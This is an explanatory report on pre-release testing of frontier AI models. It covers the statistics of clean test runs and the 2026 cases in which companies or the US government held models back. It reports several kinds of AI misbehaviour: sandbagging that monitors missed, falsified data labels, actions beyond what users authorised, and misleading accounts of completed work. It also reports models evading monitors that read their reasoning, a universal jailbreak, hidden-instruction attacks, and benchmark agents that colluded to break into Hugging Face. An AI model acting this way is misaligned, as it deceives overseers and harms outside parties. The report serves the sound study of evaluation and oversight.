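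3. Testers try to defeat the safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra would read. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
4. Government institutes and private organisations get access to the model and run tests of their own.
5. The company compares the results with its own rules and decides. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions that an internal body, SAG, found that model's safeguards against cyberattacks sufficient.

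Testing before release is better at finding danger than at ruling it out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether GPT-5.5 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

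If the model had failed all ten times, the reason might have been that the testers gave it too few resources. They allowed it 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. OpenAI therefore treats capability results as a lower bound. The simulation was also easier than reality in some ways. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* points out that nobody was actively defending the network.

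A model could also do badly on a test on purpose. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the first stage of the company's regular monitoring system caught almost none of the underperformance. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when told to, but not whether it would do so on its own.

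### What a clean run proves

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers see no failures in *n* independent trials. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, so *pn* has to be about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

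After 3,000 clean trials, the model could still fail once in every 1,000 uses. If people use it 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities.

Whether this matters depends on how much harm each failure does. If each one wastes $10 of a customer's time, the total is $100,000 a day, which a large company could refund. But suppose the failure is a disaster that people would accept at most once a decade. Ten million uses a day comes to 36.5 billion in a decade, so testers would need about 110 billion trials without a failure, or thirty years' worth of use. In general, showing that a model will cause at most one expected failure in a given period takes three times that period's use in failure-free trials.

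OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' earlier work and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them with simulated tools. An automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at grade 3 or above and Sol 73 times. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so this is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on tasks of this kind.

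At Astra's rate, ten million such tasks a day would still produce about 6,300 serious flags. Neither model received a grade 4, the grade for misbehaviour as part of a broader plan, but by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, or about 550 cases a day. OpenAI warns against treating the simulation as a direct measure of safety outside the company, so these daily figures only indicate how much a test of this size leaves uncertain.

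Readers can't make such calculations if a company doesn't publish *n*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University found that the Astra card didn't give the number of test items in OpenAI's internal benchmark for false statements.

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper by two NASA researchers, considers software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, the software would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average to 114 years, but a single failure would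 give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

Software improves as programmers find and fix its faults, but the remaining faults can take too long to find by testing. Butler and Finelli studied an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If repairs kept helping at that pace, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

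The conclusion is less severe for systems that testers can run much faster than people use them. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test could reach the same target in 16 days. AI laboratories can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas Butler and Finelli thought fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten. Chen and colleagues estimated that an AI agent costs $4 an hour. At that rate, three million one-hour tests would cost $12 million and could support an upper bound of one failure in a million tests. Supporting a bound of one in a billion would cost $12 billion.

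Testing can therefore establish moderate reliability at a price that frontier companies can afford. Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Chip makers use mathematical proof to get around this limit, but proof isn't available for a model that lacks a full specification.

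### When trials are not independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each trial is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the scenario completely determines whether the model fails, repeating it adds nothing, and the testers really have 30 trials and an upper bound of 10%. For less extreme cases, statisticians estimate an effective number of trials:

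*n*<sub>effective</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

Two tests of Astra show how much the choice of scenario can matter. In OpenAI's test with the unauthorised target, Astra never attacked that target, while GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute simulated a difficult hacking challenge in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In that simulation, Astra attacked outsiders, for example by submitting malicious code to a public software project. These attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it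 out more explicitly.

A tester who ran the test 100 times using only the explicit wording would have had a 67% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the 3/*n* rule would have given an upper bound of 3%, a quarter of the 12% failure rate under the other wording. OpenAI similarly says that its own clean result is limited evidence about other tasks, because it came from two planted services in unusually hard challenges.

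Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. This could also make a model look worse than it is. The institute noted that if Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are simulated, the 60 failures are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute was running further experiments to find out whether this was the case.

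Trials can also share a grader that misses the same thing every time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI removed descriptions of one category of misbehaviour at a time from its monitor's instructions to test whether the monitor could still detect it. The monitor gave 95% of the serious cases a grade of 2 or above, but gave fewer than half of them the grade 3 they deserved. Human reviewers mainly looked at grades 3 and 4, so they could easily have missed a new kind of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI was working on ways to catch such cases at the lower grades.

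The same problem affects layers of protection. Suppose a model's training, a screening program and a monitor each miss one attack in 100. If they fail independently, one attack in a million gets through, but if the same trick gets past all three, the rate could be closer to one in 100. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written programs in parallel, arguing that no experiment could show that the programs would fail independently at the very low rates that matter.

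The assumption fails completely with an attacker, because someone who finds a working method will use it again. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of getting forbidden help that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Even if ordinary users had made 3,000 requests without a failure, the failure rate for someone with the jailbreak would still have been close to 100%.

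### What outside testers could check

OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute reported the jailbreak, but the institute could not verify the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI's evidence that the update worked came from other outside testers it had engaged. OpenAI reported that the safeguards in their final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak those testers had found and verified.

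That is useful evidence about known attacks, but it doesn't show how long a skilled team would need to find another. The institute's original attack had taken six hours, so a second attempt on a working copy would probably not have taken long. This gap in the evidence came from how the parties arranged the test and had little to do with statistical limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, and that outside testing has limited value if companies have no duty to act on it. It also concedes that the updated safeguards may be robust and that OpenAI can ban suspicious accounts.

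Outside testers may also examine a model that differs from the one customers get. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI released a slightly different one on 23 April. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model. It had not systematically tried to jailbreak the safeguards, so it was unsure whether they would stop a determined user.

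Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, ran many more trials on Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the rate of falsification in that case is about one in 6,700 runs.

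Apollo nevertheless wrote that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. It had only three days for testing, and references to being under evaluation appeared in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Even twenty thousand trials can't remove the doubt this raises about whether the trials resemble ordinary use.

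80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation with a podcast, summarised this as the testers telling OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. That is broader than Apollo's statement, which concerned its own results. The podcast's policy argument is stronger. It says that a law requiring companies to prove a model safe before continuing would be only as good as the tests.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, said in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less in tests, because those models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI partly addressed this concern when it compared Astra with Sol, by excluding tasks in which either model's written reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags. This suggests real improvement, but the check can't exclude cases in which a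 model recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Some tests have also become too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it said that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. UK government testers estimated a different horizon, based on mathematics problems that a model solves without writing out any reasoning. Their estimate for Astra was 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, could only place Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, because the model came close to the maximum score on the available tasks. Such a test can show a company that its model has passed a warning level, but not by how much.

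Outside testers may also need the company's permission to publish their findings. When METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report because METR had received sensitive information. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, which helps readers judge it, but a tester that needs such permission is less independent than the term "third-party" suggests.

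### How long testers get

Complaints about rushed testing became prominent in 2025. METR had limited time to test OpenAI's o3 model and noted that longer tests usually give more complete results. The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check a forthcoming OpenAI release. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. These details come from TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, a second-hand account that deserves some caution.

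METR found in a short test that o3 was strongly inclined to cheat for higher scores. Short tests can reliably catch common faults. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, 50 independent runs will miss the problem only about 0.5% of the time. Short tests are more likely to miss rare faults and clever attacks. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes an average of 60 hours of expert work, with the same chance of success in every hour. One expert working for 40 hours would miss it about half the time, while five experts working for 40 hours each would miss it about 4% of the time.

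According to the 2026 system cards, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and Apollo had three days with Astra, including only two with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. The UK AI Security Institute also had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well monitors would catch the model misbehaving as an agent. These periods exclude OpenAI's own testing, which included a period of restricted use inside the company. They also don't establish that testing is getting shorter, because the organisations did different work and nobody has published a consistent series of testing times.

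Testers are short of time partly because a model keeps changing until its launch. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the final hours because developers are still adjusting the model, its software and the grading, as The Next Web reported. Testers can start early on a version that customers will never use, or wait for the final version and have hardly any time before launch. Giving them a month with the final version requires finishing the model and then holding it for a month, so speed and safety conflict here even if every test runs perfectly.

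### Ten times as much computing

Huang predicted that the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold. If testers used it all for more independent trials, 3,000 clean runs would become 30,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. At ten million uses a day, the possible failures would fall from 10,000 a day to 1,000. If use of the model also grew tenfold, they would return to 10,000.

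Capability tests would benefit most directly from more computing. GPT-5.5's performance in hacking tests was still rising at the UK institute's token limits, so higher limits would show more accurately what a determined attacker could do with it. More computing would also allow more monitoring and longer simulated tasks.

How much extra computing improves behaviour tests depends on how testers use it. For the 30 scenarios with a correlation of 0.1, running each one 1,000 times instead of 100 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate only from 1.09% to 1.01%. Writing 300 scenarios and running each 100 times lowers it to 0.11%. Both options use the same amount of computing, but the second requires someone to think of 270 new ways the model might fail.

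AI systems can do some of that thinking. OpenAI already uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and the company generated half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training. This makes Huang's prediction more plausible than it looks from a simple count of trials, though attackers built from similar models may overlook the same weaknesses. Defenders also start far behind attackers. In Anderson's example with a million bugs, ten times as much testing would raise the defender's chance of finding the particular bug an attacker has found from 1% to about 10%.

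More computing power would hardly reduce other limits. An agent's behaviour on its twentieth day of work may depend on replies from real people, and more chips wouldn't make them reply faster. To extend METR's measurements, someone has to design longer tasks and work out how long they take a skilled person, and a single 200-hour task is five weeks of full-time work. Apollo can't learn from extra trials whether a model would behave the same way if it thought nobody was testing it. The UK institute already had enough computing power to break GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. To check the repair, it needed a correctly configured copy and a little more time, which OpenAI could presumably have supplied by launching slightly later.

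## What happened when AI companies withheld or restricted models

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to delay a language model on safety grounds. It had built GPT-2, which could write passable news articles, and feared that people would use it for disinformation and spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own reproduction. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never dangerous enough to need one.

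The models that companies held back in 2026 could do far more damage than those held back earlier, and the US government made some of the decisions. In the table, a hold on a whole model ends when its intended customers get access to it or to a successor.

| Model | Who decided | Who kept access | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | OpenAI | Research partners | 14 February to 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
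| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | 7 April to 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| Mythos-level hacking functions | Anthropic | Vetted security teams | From 7 April | 182 days by 6 October, and continuing |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government | No customers | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | US government | No customers | 12 to 26 June | 14 days, longer for partners abroad |
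| GPT-5.6 | US government | Customers it approved | From late June | About two weeks planned |
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions | OpenAI | Trusted testers | From 3 September | 75 days by 17 November, and continuing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No customers | Shelved 28 September, successor released 17 November | 50 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Governments and vetted partners | 30 September to 13 October | 13 days |

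### When the company decided

Anthropic followed a rule much like Huang's with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company did not plan to release it generally. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

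Anthropic said it was waiting for safeguards that could stop customers from misusing such a model. On 2 June, it admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing and said those safeguards did not exist yet (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that it considered strong enough. Only selected Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

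The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also set the safeguards to block many more harmless requests than in any earlier launch, so some of the extra confidence came from making the product less useful.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by waiting. It promised partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview but planned to charge them after that. The announcement also brought the company much attention, and the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Anthropic was short of computing power that spring, so it might have struggled to serve the model to millions of users anyway. The case shows that a company will hold a model back when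 it has doubts, but perhaps not that it will do so when the expense is great.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but withheld certain functions. Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Selected organisations got access on 3 September, and most paying customers were to follow within days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* adds that free users and those on the cheapest paid plan did not get access. The model would review code for security problems but would not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

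The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, never reached customers. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped the planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. The model had also done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* did not identify.

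GPT-6.1 had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and preventing it from taking unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of safety and alignment that "there's a trade-off". An agent that keeps trying when it is blocked is more useful, but also more likely to get around restrictions that someone put there on purpose.

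Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which seemed to ease that trade-off. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. Huang could cite this as an example of a company taking a little longer and releasing a better model that was no less safe.

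However, the report also found that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault in its reports on its own work. GPT-6.2 was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so the results don't show how much of GPT-6.1's problem the company had fixed. At the same time, OpenAI tightened access to the hacking functions, limiting the version with fewer refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

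Google released a competing model while OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.2. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for vetted cybersecurity partners and gave no date for a public release, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. It opened the model to developers and paying subscribers on 13 October, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on a composite of benchmarks at 60% of the cost per task, although the comparison used introductory prices.

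This is some evidence against the simplest economic models, in which no company holds back alone. But OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so it had less to lose than a company with nothing else to sell. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for an improved Astra.

Argon's restricted phase, a two-week preview for trusted partners, was the shortest of the companies' holds. Google kept testing the model during the preview, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, but the company had said from the start that paying customers would get access next. The preview looks much like an ordinary staged launch, so it is weak evidence about what Google would do with a model it distrusted.

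### When the government decided

In May, before Fable 5 existed, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to thezvi in *AI #167*. Anthropic expanded access on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government.

Fable 5 is a harder test for Huang's rule, because Anthropic trusted the model and the government did not. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. In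 a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, the company complained that the government had not given specific details of its concern.

Anthropic's own tests suggested that the bypass was not very dangerous. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could have checked it using models already on the market. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

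The government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June for over 100 American companies and agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then, the suspension had cost Anthropic money, and critics in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) argued that it had given Chinese developers time to catch up. Legion, a legal technology company, had sued the government over its loss of access. The National Security Agency, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, also reportedly lost access to it during the dispute.

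The case supports Huang's claim that existing law is enough more than it supports his rule for companies. The government stopped a release within days without a new statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. But export controls target foreigners, and an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. Huang's rule would have left the model on sale, since Anthropic had confidence in it. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily.

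About two weeks after the Fable order, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, according to Hashim in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly wrote to staff that the government would approve early customers one by one and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. NDTV Profit describes OpenAI as complying with a government request. The difference between a request and an order may not have mattered much after what had just happened to Anthropic.

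Two White House offices reportedly made the decision because of the model's hacking abilities. Hashim also cites an Axios report that the delay was partly meant to let the government finish building its own system for testing models. If so, part of the delay had nothing to do with GPT-5.6's faults. Finishing the system was a reasonable use of the delay, but a better-prepared government would not have needed the extra time.

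Hashim called the result a licensing regime without defined standards, though he was glad the government was acting at all. OpenAI said such oversight should not become the long-term default. Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass would have scored low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Such a score would have given the company and the government something specific to debate before anyone turned the model off. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and said the eventual rules should be law.

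### How much time a hold can buy

Suppose a company keeps a dangerous capability from the public for *h* months. Suppose also that *g* months after the hold begins, someone else offers the same capability without effective restrictions. The hold then buys whichever time is shorter:

time bought = min(*h*, *g*)

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nearly nine months, but the Brown reproduction appeared after about six. Withholding it for the last three months did very little to prevent misuse, because anyone determined to misuse such a model could already have downloaded one.

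In 2026, the most likely source of an unrestricted equivalent to a withheld or restricted model was an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run a copy and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

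By 6 October, Anthropic had restricted Mythos-level hacking functions for six months. If its lead, *g*, was four months, the restriction gained four months and had lost most of its value by 7 August. If *g* was seven months, the restriction had gained six months and could gain one more. Anthropic expected a longer lead. On 2 June, it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, or about 8 to 14 months after the restriction began, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

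Much of the disagreement over Fable 5 was about what the bypass unlocked, which determines *g* in the same formula. If publicly available models could already do the same things, *g* was zero and the 19-day suspension gained no time. The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards to the model's more dangerous abilities. If they could, *g* was probably several months and the suspension gained the full 19 days.

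The measured gap is only a rough guide to *g* because it compares scores on particular tests. An open-weight model can match a closed one at programming and still be far behind at breaking into a defended network. The first unrestricted rival might also be a closed model with poor safeguards or a stolen copy of the original, and either could arrive sooner than an open-weight equivalent.

Release dates can also distort the measurement. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open-weight developer matches it in July. The gap between releases is four months, although the laboratory had a six-month lead. If the laboratory had waited until June, the gap would have been one month, even though neither developer's abilities had changed. The longer laboratories withhold models, the smaller the gap will seem compared with their real lead.

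Withholding a model may also lengthen the real gap between its developer and rivals, because rivals need access to the model to train a weaker one on its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2. But when a developer announces that its model can find thousands of serious flaws, every rival learns that building such a model is worthwhile.

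This arithmetic doesn't apply well to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was mainly worried about what the model would do on its own while working for ordinary customers. A rival's agent with similar abilities wouldn't make GPT-6.1 safer to use, so withholding it could prevent harm until the fault was fixed. Huang's rule works best for this kind of defect, where the danger comes from the particular product rather than from a capability that others will soon have.

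Companies kept producing new models while they held others back. Anthropic had a new Mythos model nine weeks after announcing the first, and OpenAI followed GPT-6.1 with a more capable version after seven weeks. An opinion piece in Observer recommends this arrangement, in which companies keep developing at full speed and test models like new drugs before release. Delaying each release by four months would give defenders four months' warning before each advance, but the advances would come just as often, so a fixed delay is no substitute for pacing.

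### What defenders did with the time

Organisations that could fix their own software made good use of Mythos Preview. By 22 May, about six weeks into the programme, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Most of these figures count all the flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

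Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were real and serious. If that rate holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

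If all 75 fixes came in the six weeks after the announcement, maintainers were fixing about 50 serious flaws a month. At that pace, fixing 3,900 would take six and a half years. To finish within four to seven months, they would have to work about 11 to 20 times faster. Anthropic expected the pace to pick up, since many reports were recent and a fix took two weeks on average. It also thought it had missed some fixes that maintainers made quietly.

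By convention, people who find a flaw wait up to 90 days before publishing it, so that the developer can fix it first. For a flaw reported on 22 May, that period ends on 20 August, nearly two weeks after a four-month lead would have run out. Users still have to install the fix once it is released.

Schneier thought something was wrong with Anthropic's data because so few of the flaws had been fixed, and he objected that the company was asking people to trust it without publishing details. Anthropic says that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. This is true, but withholding the details leaves outsiders unable to check most of the company's claims. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest otherwise, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Mozilla's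 comparison is less informative because it involved different versions of Firefox and perhaps different amounts of effort.

Limited access kept the model from many defenders as well as from attackers. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number. By then, customers had used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers were mostly companies repairing their own code, so the figure is not comparable with the 75 open-source fixes. Still, it suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs often held defenders up more than the lack of a stronger model. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, to which any qualifying security team could apply.

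### Missing comparisons

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Suppose criminals would have used it to carry out ten major attacks over the next nine weeks, but without it they carried out six using other tools. The public would see the six attacks and might conclude that withholding the model had failed, although it had prevented four. If there had been no attacks, people could conclude that the model had never been dangerous, as some did about GPT-2.

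Researchers might be able to check whether attackers later tried to use flaws that Glasswing partners had already fixed, or flaws that maintainers had not fixed in time. This would give some idea of whether defenders had worked on the right problems during their head start, but it would not show how many attacks a public release would have caused.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. The Free Press Journal called the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer withholding a model over safety, but it could count only the cases that became public. Google had planned to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro before moving on to Argon, according to Engadget. A company can abandon a model because it is unsafe, disappointing, or too expensive to run, and outsiders cannot tell which. Companies may therefore withhold unsafe models more often than the record suggests. They may also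 release models despite serious internal doubts, and the record would show those cases as ordinary launches.

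## Incidents during training and testing, before any release

By the time a company decides whether to release a model, its engineers have already trained it, often with tools that let it run code, and tested how much damage it can do. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that the company never meant to release, so no release decision could have prevented the attack.

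### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken into a target program. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access but could install software through a shared internal service. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers, to measure the most the models could do.

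Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another on the shared service.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used this improvised message board. Those 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product.

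Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face's engineers, whose timeline appears in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about the scoring. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

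Once they could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters (groups of linked computers). They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no tampering with its public models or software.

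The damage was therefore limited, but it affected Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, while its staff worked around the clock. Safeguards had been off for the agents in the test, but when the staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

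The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the American law against computer intrusion. Huang has said existing law on unauthorised entry covers harms like these, but such laws usually depend on intent, which is hard to establish when a company's agents do something the company did not want.

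### Eight weeks of warnings

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day, a week after the attack ended and 12 days after agents in the test first reached the internet.

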